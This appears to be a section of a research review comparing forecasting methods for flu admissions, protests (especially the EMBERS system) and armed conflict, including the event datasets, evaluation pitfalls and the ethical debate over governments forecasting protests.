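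*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for the ensemble and for a baseline that repeats the previous week's figure with a range around it. The reductions below are for national admissions and are calculated from those scores.

| Season | Reduction in interval score | Reduction in error of the central estimate | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
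|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 30% | 15% | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 26% | 14% | 91% |
| 2024–25 | 44% | 39% | 92% |

In the first two seasons, much of the ensemble's advantage came from better ranges rather than better central estimates. The ranges were still too narrow, especially in 2022–23, when almost one outcome in five fell outside the 95% range.

Individual models are less reliable. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021-22 and 2022-23 seasons* reports a comparison in which only six of 23 models beat the baseline. Rankings also change from year to year. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes a model that ranked 24th of 27 on the interval score in 2023–24 and first of 36 the next season, after its designers improved it.

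This makes it hard to give the best models more weight. Frutos and colleagues tried weights based on the previous two, four or six weeks. At least one weighted ensemble beat the plain median in each season, but it was not consistently the same one. In 2022–23, two of the weighted averages had national scores about 3.5 times as bad as the median's. The plain median is safer for anyone who has to choose a method before the season starts.

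Rapid changes remain the main weakness of these forecasts. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (2026) reports that accuracy fell during such changes in the 2025–26 season. The November 2026 forecast gave a fourfold range, from 8,300 to 34,400 admissions, for the week ending 28 November, which was less than three weeks away.

### Whether searches improve the best forecasts

The hub rankings compare whole models that differ in many ways, so they can't show whether searches or posts help. For example, *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* reports that Carnegie Mellon University's entry in the US Covid hub used surveys and insurance claims for some of its forecasts. Measuring what those signals contributed requires comparing the same model with and without them.

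In *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) made such a comparison for flu admissions, the outcome that FluSight uses. Adding raw Google Trends data to a standard time-series model based on past admissions made the model's forecasts worse. This was partly because Google reports a zero when too few people in a place search for a term, and the number of zeros in the researchers' data rose by 40% at the start of 2024.

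They cleaned the data in three steps:

1. Group search terms that rise and fall together and add up their volumes, which turns many zeros into usable numbers.
2. Smooth each series using only data from before the forecast date. Many earlier studies smoothed the whole series at once, so information from later weeks leaked into the forecasts.
3. Remove long-term trends, which may come from changes at Google rather than from flu.

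With the cleaned search data, national forecasts were 58% more accurate than those made without searches. State forecasts improved by only 24%, probably because states have sparser search data. However, the test was retrospective, and the 58% is a gain over one fairly simple model. The FluSight ensemble also beats simple models by a wide margin, so the result doesn't establish that searches would improve the ensemble. An earlier paper, *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, tested five flu seasons and reported only limited gains.

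For winter 2025–26, Public Health Wales produced live 14-day forecasts of hospital admissions for respiratory infections, partly from Google searches, visits to a health service website and laboratory tests. Wilmes, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Can Web Searches and PCR Tests Predict Hospital Admissions?*, report that the models were generally accurate but did worse at some points, including the start of the flu season. They suggest that media coverage may have distorted the web data. They also had trouble getting some data on time. Their published summary doesn't compare the models with a projection from past admissions, so it doesn't show whether the web data improved the forecasts.

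## Forecasting protests from announcements and online talk

Protest forecasters have no equivalent of the weekly official count that flu forecasters use, and the number of protests can jump overnight, while flu counts change gradually. But organisers often announce a protest's date and place. EMBERS, which began emailing alerts for ten Latin American countries in November 2012, used both these announcements and less direct signs of unrest.

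IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, funded EMBERS with a contract worth over $22 million, according to Virginia Tech's *Network Science*. EMBERS was one of three competing teams, and Virginia Tech reports that it had won by the time the tournament ended in March 2014. Goodman's *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter* also describes it as the most successful of the three. EMBERS sent out its alerts before anyone knew the outcomes, and analysts at MITRE compared them with their own catalogue of newspaper reports. This makes EMBERS stronger evidence than the many studies that made their forecasts after the protests had happened.

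### The five models

EMBERS ran five models side by side. A full alert gave a date, a city, the group protesting, the reason and a probability.

The *planned-protest model* looked for announcements. In their paper on planned protests, Muthiah and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. Find a phrase that suggests a planned protest. The list had 112 phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets. Each was a flexible rule, such as any form of "plan" followed within a few words by any form of "protest".
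2. Find a future date and work out which day it means. In a tweet from 10 June 2014, "Friday" meant 13 June.
3. Work out the place.

Experts supplied the first few phrases. Software then took sentences that mentioned a future date and searched them for other words with the same grammatical link to "protest", "strike" and similar nouns. An expert checked the results.

Finding a protest's location is difficult because an article may also name the reporter's city or the newspaper's home town. For news and blogs, the model used *probabilistic soft logic*, in which a statement can be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose "this article names Los Ángeles" has a value of 0.9, and "that name means the city in Chile" has a value of 0.8. Under a rule that combines them, "this article is about Los Ángeles, Chile" should have a value of at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. Many such rules apply at once,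 and the software finds the values that violate them least. Place names have twice the weight of clues in people's titles, such as "mayor of Buenos Aires".

The model excluded tweets with fewer than 20 retweets to avoid false alerts. It also used Facebook event pages, most of which already listed a date and place.

The *volume model* used word counts instead of announcements. Each day, it counted the protest words in tweets that contained at least three terms from a list of 614 words, 192 phrases and the names of local politicians and parties. Its other inputs included word counts from news and blogs, exchange rates, use of the anonymous network Tor, and event counts from the news databases ICEWS and GDELT. A regression with a lasso penalty, as in ARGO, selected the most useful inputs and used them to estimate the probability of unrest in each country.

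Keyword counts alone can be a poor guide to protest activity. *Cross-Platform Digital Discourse Analysis of Iran* (2026) compared daily protest counts with protest-related keywords on Twitter and found no clear relationship. Recorded protests rose steadily, while the keywords came in irregular bursts.

A fixed word list also misses new grievances. The *query-expansion model* started with a few words such as "protest" and "march", collected matching tweets, then searched again with the most distinctive words in them. The list usually stopped changing after three to five rounds, and the model then looked for clusters of matching tweets in one area. In Venezuela in 2014, it detected protests over a shortage of toilet paper, which few experts would have put on a list beforehand.

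The *cascade model* measured how protest talk spread among Twitter users. If someone posted about protest and a follower did the same within a set time, the model added the follower's tweet to the cascade. It then checked the follower's own followers, and continued until nobody else posted in time. A second version followed mentions and retweets. In *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades*, Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues (2015) used the size, duration and growth of these cascades to estimate the chance of a protest one or two days later.

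The *past-frequency model* used the last three months of MITRE's catalogue and no online traces. It listed every combination of place, reason, group and weekday in that period, such as teachers protesting about pay in Mexico City on a Wednesday. If a combination had occurred at least twice, the model predicted it again two weeks ahead. It ignored about two-thirds of the combinations because they had occurred only once.

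### Merging and suppressing alerts

Models that share sources often find the same protest. When two alerts had the same place, reason, group and date, EMBERS discarded the second. If only the dates differed, by at most two days, it treated the second as an update.

Some models could not supply every detail of an alert, so the system filled in missing ones with the most likely values from past protests. If a model predicted a kind of protest that was very unusual for a city, the system could also move the alert to a nearby city where such protests were more common. These changes probably made the average alert more accurate, but they also shifted alerts towards places where protests were already common, which is unhelpful when unrest reaches a new town.

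Finally, EMBERS estimated each alert's quality score from how earlier alerts had done, and withheld alerts that fell below a threshold. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that this filtering raised the most common quality score from about 2.25 to about 3.2 out of 4. It also lowered recall, because some of the withheld alerts would have matched real protests.

### How the scoring worked

The quality score is the sum of four parts, each worth up to one point:

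- **Date:** 1 minus one-seventh for each day of error, down to zero.
- **Place:** one-third each for the right country, state and city.
- **Reason:** one-third for predicting civil unrest at all, one-third for the right cause, and one-third for whether it was violent.
- **Group:** 1 if right, 0 if wrong.

Suppose an alert's date is two days off and its city is wrong, but its state, reason and group are correct. Its score is 5/7 + 2/3 + 1 + 1, or about 3.4.

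Another version of the place score uses distance: 0.33 + 0.66 × (1 − *d*/300), where *d* is the error in kilometres, up to 300. If the forecast city was 60 km from the right one, the place score rises from 0.67 to 0.86 and the total to about 3.6.

Before scoring, software matched alerts to protests by choosing the pairs that gave the highest total quality. A pair was eligible if the alert and the protest were in the same country, the predicted and actual dates were no more than seven days apart, and the alert came before the newspaper report. A stricter rule also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 km of each other.

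The looser rule is so generous that an alert for a teachers' march in northern Mexico could match an unrelated farmers' protest in the south five days later. The pair would score only about 1 out of 4, but it would count as a success for both precision and recall. Every eligible pair gets at least two-thirds of a point for having the right country and predicting unrest.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured lead time from the alert to the newspaper report of a protest, rather than to the protest itself. In one of their examples, EMBERS predicted on 27 December 2013 that a protest would take place in Quito, Ecuador, on 4 January. The protest took place on 2 January, and a newspaper reported it on 5 January. The official lead time was therefore nine days, though the alert came only six days before the protest. An alert sent on 3 or 4 January, after the protest, would also have counted.

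### Results compared with past frequency

For one month around the start of 2014, Ramakrishnan and colleagues report an average quality score of 3.11, a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.82 and a lead time of 8.9 days. They also give each model's quality score.

| Model | Quality score | Countries with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Past frequency | 3.00 | 10 |
| Cascades | 3.00 | 2 |
| Query expansion | 2.97 | 10 |
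| Volume | 2.88 | 6 |
| Planned protest | 2.76 | 9 |
| All models combined | 3.11 | 10 |

A model that only repeated recent protests came within 0.11 points of the whole system's quality score. But the score covers only alerts that matched a protest, so a model that predicts a few routine protests and misses everything else can still score well. The other models were necessary for high recall.

For comparison, the researchers built a *base-rate model*, which issued alerts according to how often protests had occurred in the previous three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher than this model under the looser matching rule and 1.0 higher under the stricter one. The larger gain under the stricter rule suggests that EMBERS was better especially at predicting where protests would take place. In a separate test on unusually large surges, EMBERS did clearly better than the base-rate model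 in months of major unrest, such as June 2013, but about the same in an ordinary month.

IARPA set targets for the end of each year. Muthiah and colleagues list them with the results in their account of four years of EMBERS. Each cell below gives the target, then the result.

| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 1 / 3.89 | 3 / 7.54 | 7 / 9.76 |
| Probability score | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.88 |
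| Quality score | 3.00 / 2.57 | 3.25 / 3.10 | 3.50 / 3.40 |
| Recall | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Precision | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.87 |

EMBERS missed the quality target every year and narrowly missed the final recall target. In the second year, precision rose sharply while recall fell, as usually happens when a system issues fewer, more certain alerts.

The team found the lead-time target the easiest to meet, because organisers sometimes announce protests weeks ahead. The past-frequency model also helped because it issued alerts two weeks ahead by design. Forecasters can predict a routine weekly protest almost as far ahead as they like, so a long average lead time does not show that a system detected unrest early.

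The probabilities EMBERS gave its alerts seem to have added little to its average probability score. The score for each alert is 1 − (*o* − *p*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the alert matched a protest and 0 if it did not. In month 24, 94% of alerts matched, so giving every alert a probability of 94% would have scored about 0.94, compared with 0.89 for EMBERS. In month 36, the same approach would have scored about 0.89, just above the system's 0.88. However, a forecaster would know the exact success rate only afterwards.

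### How much announcements could predict

The planned-protest model had the lowest quality score, but its alerts were the easiest to check because an analyst could read the announcement. The paper on planned protests gives results for March 2014, using the stricter matching rule.

| Source | Precision | Recall | Lead time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | 0.69 | 0.35 | 4.6 |
| Twitter | 0.97 | 0.15 | 2.8 |
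| Facebook | 0.74 | 0.03 | 2.4 |
| All combined | 0.73 | 0.51 | 4.1 |

The recalls of the three sources add up to 0.53, only slightly more than their combined recall, so the sources found mostly different protests. The model anticipated about half of all recorded protests. In the team's sample of 288 protests, 78% had an advance announcement, which suggests that the model found roughly two-thirds of the protests that could have been found from announcements. Its recall ranged from 0.80 in Argentina and Chile to 0.03 in El Salvador.

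HRL Laboratories, one of the rival teams, built a system that relied almost entirely on announcements. In *Using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest*, Compton, Lee and colleagues (2014) report that they collected 144,167 tweets with protest words on 1 March 2013. Only 1,512 of these mentioned a future date, and only 36 of those also passed the system's location test.

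The researchers read 2,859 of the remaining posts and found only 108 that were irrelevant, such as posts about a concert or a football match. But of 2,596 forecasts for July to November 2013, only 1,192 (46%) matched the exact date of a protest in the news and were within 100 km of it. Some announced protests may not have happened, and newspapers may have missed others. EMBERS's precision is higher partly because its rules are more forgiving, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

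### Brazil in June 2013

In June 2013, a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais set off Brazil's largest unrest since 1992. In a draft from March 2014, Ramakrishnan and colleagues said that EMBERS had forecast the "uptick and downtick" of these protests. In the version published that August, they said it had "successfully forecast" them. In 2016, Muthiah and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the earlier paper, acknowledged that EMBERS had missed the start of the protests.

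EMBERS did forecast much of what followed, including the growth in protests later that month and their spread to other cities. It issued an alert for Fortaleza the day before about 5,000 protesters clashed with police near the football stadium there. The 2014 claims are therefore fair for the later weeks, but most readers would take "forecast the protests" to include their start, when a warning is most valuable. HRL's system also underestimated the first wave.

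The planned-protest model produced about 68% of the alerts in this period. Once the movement had begun, people used social networks and the press to organise further marches, which gave the model announcements it could detect. Even so, it tracked the Brazilian protests less well than the Venezuelan protests of early 2014. The team's explanation is that most of the later Brazilian protests were not planned.

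Cadena and colleagues tested the cascade model on the same month after the fact and reported that it could predict even such unexpected events, with an accuracy of 0.83. But protests took place on 29 of the 30 days, so issuing an alert every day would have given an accuracy of 0.97. The model issued 26 alerts, missing four protest days and giving a false alarm on the only day without a protest. Its estimated probabilities did peak when the protests became nationwide and violent, which is more useful evidence than the accuracy figure.

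Muthiah and colleagues also tested EMBERS on "surprising" events, such as this one. They used the previous three months to calculate how many protests to expect for each combination of country, group and reason, and looked for counts more than five standard deviations from that number. They conclude that EMBERS forecast these surges consistently. However, the test treats a whole month as one surge, so an alert in late June for protests that had begun weeks earlier still counts. The test therefore shows that EMBERS could follow an uprising, but not that it could predict the start of one.

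### Two misses with technical causes

Two other large misses came from errors in reading dates. In December 2014, Mexicans were protesting over the disappearance of 43 students. EMBERS predicted a nationwide protest for 1 December but did not predict its size or the individual cities. Protesters had chosen the date because President Peña Nieto had taken office on that day two years earlier. Many tweets gave it as "#1Dmx", which the software did not recognise as a date.

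In March 2015, around a million Brazilians demanded the removal of President Rousseff. EMBERS detected the beginning of the protests but not their sudden rise. The team had recently switched to a new date-reading program, HeidelTime, which did not support Portuguese. They adapted it by translating its Spanish rules, but the translated rules worked badly, so the planned-protest model missed many announcements.

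In these cases, unlike at the start of the 2013 protests, people had already published the information, but the system failed to read it. The team later fixed the Portuguese rules. Operators of such systems should test each language separately after every software change, since a drop in alerts can look like a quiet month.

### What social media added

Muthiah and colleagues ran EMBERS with only social media, and then with only news, blogs and other sources, to measure what each type of source contributed. The changes below are relative to the full system.

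| Sources used | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media only | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| Other sources only | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |

Without social media, EMBERS missed a third of the protests it would otherwise have caught, but its remaining alerts were more accurate and came earlier on average. Social media alerts tended to come shortly before the event, so removing them raised the average lead time even if EMBERS predicted no individual protest sooner.

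Precision could rise by 79% only if the full system's precision in this test was 56% or less, far below the 87% reported for month 36. The test therefore shows what each source contributed under one set of conditions, and those contributions may differ when the system issues fewer alerts.

### Planned and spontaneous protest

These results broadly fit the team's division of protests by whether the cause and timing are known. The table also shows which part of EMBERS best suits each type.

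| Type | Cause | Timing | Most useful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Known | Known | Planned protest |
| Recurring | Unknown | Known | Past frequency |
| Spontaneous | Known | Unknown | Query expansion or cascades, once people start talking |
| "Black swan" | Unknown | Unknown | None at the start |

The label "unknown" is odd for recurring protests, since the mothers who gather weekly in Argentina and Chile have a well-known cause.

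A wave of protests can also change type within days. Brazil's protests began spontaneously, and people then announced some of the later marches in advance. A forecaster may therefore be able to predict the fifth protest but not the first, and averaging accuracy over both hides the difference. Muthiah and colleagues suggest further research on the precursors of spontaneous protests, which could help identify which events will trigger them.

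### Whether governments should have such forecasts

Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that protests show a government what its citizens care about most, and that a forecast lets it respond sooner. If the government settles the grievance, people may call off the protest, which avoids lost working hours and policing costs. Forecasts can also help the authorities protect peaceful marchers from violent groups. Compton and colleagues add practical uses, such as diverting cargo from a port that is about to close.

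Muthiah and colleagues acknowledge that both democratic and authoritarian governments could abuse such systems. They propose making governments accountable rather than banning the research. They also see a possible benefit under dictatorships, which often collapse because the rulers don't know what citizens think. Better information might persuade some rulers to negotiate a transition, but it might also help them suppress opposition sooner, and the paper offers no evidence about which is more likely.

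Grill (2021) makes the most detailed objection in *Future Protest Made Risky*, which examined 53 papers on forecasting unrest and found that most did not discuss harm to protesters. Grill argues that the early-response argument rests on a misunderstanding of protest. People usually state their demands before they march, and they march because the authorities have refused. A government that has already rejected a demand can use a forecast to obstruct the protest, and it can learn about grievances without a forecast by asking people directly.

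This objection is persuasive for long-running disputes, such as the one over Mexico's missing students, where the government almost certainly knew about the demands. It is weaker for small local grievances that officials in the capital never hear about. But EMBERS sent its alerts to an American intelligence agency rather than to the governments that could settle those grievances, so its use did little to support the argument about responsive government. Brookings' *Uncomfortable Ground Truths* (2020) places EMBERS among systems built on the belief that governments can intervene in events they foresee.

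The planned-protest model uses only public announcements. Police can find the announcement of a large march without it, but software can also follow hundreds of small groups at once. Some of the research also goes beyond dates and places. Cadena and colleagues calculated which Twitter users a cascade depends on, and found that removing about 10 to 20% of users could greatly reduce its size. They were studying how cascades form, but a government could use the same calculation to decide which accounts to block.

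Grill also objects to the claim that public posts are free for anyone to analyse, citing a survey in which most users did not know that researchers studied tweets, and most thought researchers should ask permission. Companies can use the same methods to anticipate strikes and union organising. Grill therefore calls for an end to this kind of research and its use by government agencies, but accepts that forecasts might have legitimate uses, such as uncovering human rights abuses or drawing attention to protests a government is trying to hide.

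*Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction* (2025) applies the announcement method to Indian news, to help officials "maintain law and order", and tries to identify the people and organisations involved. *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* (2026) notes that privacy still gets little attention in studies of protest photographs. A leaked draft of the European Union's AI law listed predicting social unrest as a high-risk use, which would have required strict transparency. According to Grill, the official 2021 proposal apparently dropped that listing.

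## Forecasting unrest and conflict from counts of reported events

Armed groups rarely announce an attack, so researchers can't forecast most wars from announcements. They instead count events that newspapers have already reported, such as protests, threats and battles, and look for patterns that tend to come before violence. EMBERS used such counts as one of many inputs. A forecast based mainly on these counts has to be more accurate than one based only on a place's own recent record of violence.

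### From a news sentence to a monthly count

Most event-coding software works through an article one sentence at a time. As Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), in *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events*, explain, it splits the sentence into subject, verb and object, then assigns the action to a category from a fixed list. Parus Analytics, the consultancy of the political scientist Philip Schrodt, gives an example that begins "Iraqi leaders criticized Turkey on Monday for bombing Kurdish militants in northern Iraq". The software turned it into two records:

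| Who acted | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi government (IRQ GOV) | Criticised (111) | Turkey (TUR) |
| Turkey (TUR) | Bombed (223) | Kurdish rebels in Iraq (IRQKRD REB) |

The program looks up names and verb phrases in dictionaries. The dictionary for CAMEO, a widely used list of actions, has 15,000 phrases. Researchers can also score each action by how hostile or cooperative it is.

The second record is less reliable because the bombing may have happened days before the criticism, and other articles may mention it again weeks later. Software that processes each sentence separately often can't tell a new event from another mention of an old one.

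A forecaster then turns the records into model inputs:

1. Choose the places and types of event to count.
2. Merge records that describe the same event.
3. Count the events of each type in each place and month, entering zero where there are none.
4. Take logarithms, usually after adding one, so that a few huge counts don't dominate.
5. Pair each month's counts with what happened a set number of months later, and fit the model to those pairs.

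*Forecasting Geopolitical Events with a Sparse Temporal Fusion Transformer* (2025) sorts GDELT's records for five Middle Eastern countries into weekly counts for 97 provinces and 20 types of event, which makes 1,940 series over 522 weeks. Among the counts that aren't zero, the median is 3, but one in a hundred is above 120.

The fifth step has to allow for late data. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) forecast each month of 2018 from data that ended in October 2017. They trained twelve models, one for each lead time from three to fourteen months. They could train the December model only on inputs up to August 2016, because the outcomes fourteen months after any later input were not yet known.

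### GDELT, ICEWS and their successors

Kalev Leetaru developed the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT) and launched it in 2013. It automatically codes news from around the world and has records going back to 1979. The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) began as a US military project, and the defence company Lockheed Martin maintained it. The public ICEWS data ended on 11 April 2023, according to a software listing on Ecosyste.ms.

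POLECAT, the successor to ICEWS, uses machine learning instead of dictionaries. *POLECAT Documentation* describes a weekly release based on more than a thousand sources in seven languages. POLECAT sorts events into 18 types, while CAMEO has more than 250 codes. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) uses POLECAT records only up to July 2024, so anyone planning a live forecast should first check that new files are still appearing. It also dropped every record without a second party, which reduced 2.23 million records to about 556,000.

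Two other datasets rely on human coders. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) records political violence and protests, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records deaths in organised violence. The table gives the number of records up to 2024, as reported in *CEHA* (2024), a paper on conflict in the Horn of Africa.

| Dataset | Coded by | Records | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
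| GDELT | Software | 563 million | Running |
| ICEWS | Software | – | Ended in April 2023 |
| POLECAT | Software | 6.2 million | Check for new files |
| ACLED | People | 1.3 million | Running |
| UCDP | People | – | Running |

In March 2026, Leetaru (2026) announced new GDELT products in *soft launch of two new daily trend analysis reports*. In *Coming Soon*, the GDELT Project promises a completely rebuilt version, GDELT 5.0, which could itself cause a jump in the counts. On 20 July, UCDP published a release covering January to June 2026, according to Our World in Data's data catalogue.

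According to *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025), human coding delays even provisional records by a few weeks or more. Human coders also work mostly from the reports of news agencies such as Reuters and Agence France-Presse, so their data have many of the same gaps as automated data.

### How well the records match events

Wang and colleagues compared the protest records in GDELT and ICEWS with two datasets that involved human coders. One was the catalogue that MITRE compiled to score EMBERS. The other was SPEED, a University of Illinois database that combines human and automatic coding.

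| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GDELT and MITRE, Latin America | Correlation of 0.222 |
| ICEWS and MITRE, Latin America | Correlation of 0.229 |
| GDELT and ICEWS, Latin America | Correlation of 0.317 |
| GDELT and SPEED | 17.2% of records match by day |
| ICEWS and SPEED | 10.3% of records match by day |

A correlation of 0.222 means GDELT's counts account for only about 5% of the variation in MITRE's. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in purpose, since ICEWS was meant for strategic events, often between states, and MITRE's catalogue for local ones. Dates also matter, because if one dataset records a march on the day it took place and another on the day after, their daily counts will differ even though their monthly counts are the same. Agreement improved with weekly and monthly counts, and during large surges such as the Venezuelan protests of early 2014. The low correlations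 are therefore a bigger problem for forecasting the day of a protest than for estimating a country's risk over the next few months.

The researchers also checked whether GDELT's protest records described real protests. They started with 344,481 records that had a working link to an article. They removed repeats and articles with the wrong dates or no relevant keywords, which left 113,932 records, and a classifier labelled 49.5% of those as describing real protests. They concluded that only 21% of the valid links indicated a real protest. The record counts give about 16%, perhaps because several records can share a link.

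Northeastern University summarised this as 21% of GDELT's reported events referring to real protests. That figure makes the data sound worse than they are, because many of the rejected records were repeats, and a second report of a real march is still accurate. ICEWS did better, as about 80% of its records that passed a keyword filter were protests and fewer than 20% were duplicates.

Those tests used data up to 2014, but duplicates are still a problem. GDELT Cloud, a commercial service that codes its own events from GDELT's stream of articles, was still adding checks for repeated events in November 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) counts distinct article URLs instead of GDELT's rows, because one event can produce a row for each pair of parties and each type of action. This count is a good measure of press attention, but it still overcounts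 events, since many newspapers may publish the same agency report at different URLs.

Some researchers deliberately keep duplicate reports of an event, on the theory that editors give more space to important events. This may help a forecast, but the counts then measure news coverage rather than the number of events, and forecasters should interpret them that way.

### Uneven coverage and new sources

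These datasets all omit events that no news outlet reports. Mittermaier and colleagues review research on errors in conflict records and conclude that the location and death toll of a recorded event are usually accurate enough for forecasting. The larger uncertainty is how much violence goes unrecorded, which depends on what editors consider newsworthy and whether information can reach a reporter. A month with few recorded events may therefore have been peaceful, or it may have been violent but poorly reported, for example because telephone lines were down.

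The choice of archive also matters. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) examined these two large public archives for the first half of 2023. Each had about 100 million articles, but GDELT drew on 63,325 websites and Common Crawl News on 27,032, and only 4,626 websites appeared in both. English articles made up 36% of GDELT's total. Wang and colleagues found that the automated datasets agreed more closely on countries that the Western press covers often, such as Brazil.

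Growth in the number of sources creates false trends. GDELT has added sources over the years without fully documenting when, so a rise in recorded protests may reflect more protests or just more sources. ICEWS kept a steadier set of sources.

Hand-coded data also have this problem. ACLED's *Data update* (2026) announces a new source for Togo that supplies about 67% of the country's recorded events from May 2024 onwards and none before, so the count roughly triples that month. A model that assumed the series was consistent would treat this as a tripling of violence. ACLED warns users about this break and a smaller one, of roughly 5%, in Haiti. The added Togo data were published only in May 2026, so a retrospective forecast for 2025 that includes them uses information that was unavailable at the time.

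Forecasters can correct for general growth in the number of records by dividing the number of protest records by all records for the same country and month, as Google did with flu searches. If a new source reports mainly on violence, this correction isn't enough, and the forecaster has to keep the list of sources fixed or fit the model only to data from after that source was added.

### News tone before the Egyptian uprising

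Two years before GDELT's launch, Leetaru (2011) made a well-known claim in *Culturomics 2.0* that news can warn of unrest. The paper measured the tone of 30 years of world news, meaning how positive or negative the wording was. Leetaru reports in the abstract that tone had "forecasted" the revolutions in Egypt, Libya and Tunisia, as well as the fall of Egypt's President Mubarak.

Mubarak resigned in February 2011, and the paper appeared that September. The press release, *'Culturomics 2.0' forecasts human behavior by supercomputing global news* (2011), more accurately says that the method predicted the Arab Spring "retroactively". According to New Atlas, Leetaru used a supercomputer to look for interesting patterns in the archive and then recreated them on a smaller scale. When the outcome is already known, a search that broad will nearly always find something that changed beforehand.

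The claim therefore depends on how often similar drops in tone were not followed by an uprising. Coverage of Egypt had been about as negative only twice before in the 30 years, during the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. No Egyptian uprising followed either time, so a rule that predicted one at that level would have been right in one of three alerts.

Applying the rule to every country would probably give a much worse result. Suppose an alert requires tone to fall three standard deviations below a country's average. If tone followed a bell curve, that would happen by chance in about 0.13% of months. In 190 countries over 30 years there are 68,400 country-months, so chance would produce about 90 alerts, compared with the three revolutions in the paper's abstract. Real tone doesn't follow a bell curve exactly, so the true number could be higher or lower. To find it, researchers would have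 to fix the threshold in advance and list every drop below it in every country. Without that list, the Egyptian case is only weak evidence that news tone can forecast unrest, though it does justify testing the idea.

### Relapses and first outbreaks

Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, ran a much fairer test of news against conflict history. They define an outbreak as a month with at least one conflict death after a month with none. The risk of an outbreak is close to 40% just after a conflict ends, about 0.5% after two years and about 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the previous violence.

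A rule that predicts trouble where there has just been trouble will be right about most outbreaks, but an official would have guessed the same without a model. The researchers' "hard problem" is forecasting outbreaks in countries that have had no conflict deaths for ten years.

Their news data consist of more than four million articles from three newspapers and two news services. They used them as follows:

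1. Fit a *topic model*, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together. It produced 30 topics, such as terrorism, trade and religion, without anyone choosing the words.
2. Calculate each topic's share of the news about each country every month, along with a running total that gives recent months more weight.
3. Add three measures of conflict history: the time since the last month with any deaths, with at least 50, and with at least 500.
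4. Use a random forest of 400 decision trees to estimate the chance of an outbreak next month.
5. Move forward a month, then refit both the topics and the forest.

Refitting the topics prevents data leakage, because a topic model fitted once to the whole archive would group words using articles published after the forecast date. The test ran from February 2005 to August 2020.

The researchers measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen month with an outbreak than to a randomly chosen month without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

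| Inputs | All outbreaks | After ten years without deaths |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all outbreaks, adding news to conflict history did not measurably improve forecasts, but in the hard cases all of the model's accuracy came from news. News alone already forecast outbreaks better than conflict history did when the last violence was more than 30 months earlier. The useful topics weren't all about violence. Before hard outbreaks, stories about terrorism were nearly twice as common as in peaceful months, while stories about trade and the economy were less common.

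History's score of 0.53 is partly a result of how the test was designed. Every hard case has had at least ten peaceful years, so the three measures of history hardly differ between cases. A stronger baseline would include slow-changing facts about a country. The researchers did try adding political institutions, child mortality, conflicts in neighbouring countries and commodity prices to history and news, but this did not consistently improve the forecasts.

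There were also few hard cases, so the 95% interval for the news model's AUC of 0.79 runs from 0.72 to 0.86. Even at 0.86, most alerts would be wrong because hard outbreaks are so rare. At 0.79, a threshold that catches half of them would give false alarms in roughly 13% of peaceful months, and fewer than one alert in a hundred would be followed by an outbreak. That may be enough to decide which countries an analyst should read about, but not to justify sending peacekeepers.

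Mittermaier and colleagues explain why better data have not solved this. The known causes of conflict, such as poverty and grievances between groups, change slowly, so they help identify places at risk but are of little use in predicting when conflict will break out. Past violence is often the only input that is detailed and varies over time, but a country at peace has none to measure.

### The VIEWS competitions

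The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, has organised two forecasting competitions. In the first, teams predicted changes in the number of conflict deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most entries did worse, on common measures of error, than a model that always predicted no change. Even the most sophisticated entries failed to predict outbreaks in peaceful places.

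PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* nevertheless describes complex models as perhaps the best individual tools for the task. Both statements can be true, since some complex models beat the baseline and the organisers also used other measures. But a user would probably have done better with the no-change rule than with an entry picked at random.

The organisers concluded that asking for a single number was a mistake, because an average forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120, and only the second calls for a warning. In the 2023/24 challenge, 13 teams therefore submitted probabilities for the full range of outcomes. They used data up to April 2024 to forecast monthly deaths, from July 2024 to June 2025, in conflicts involving a government. Teams could forecast for countries worldwide, or for squares about 55 km wide in Africa and the Middle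 East.

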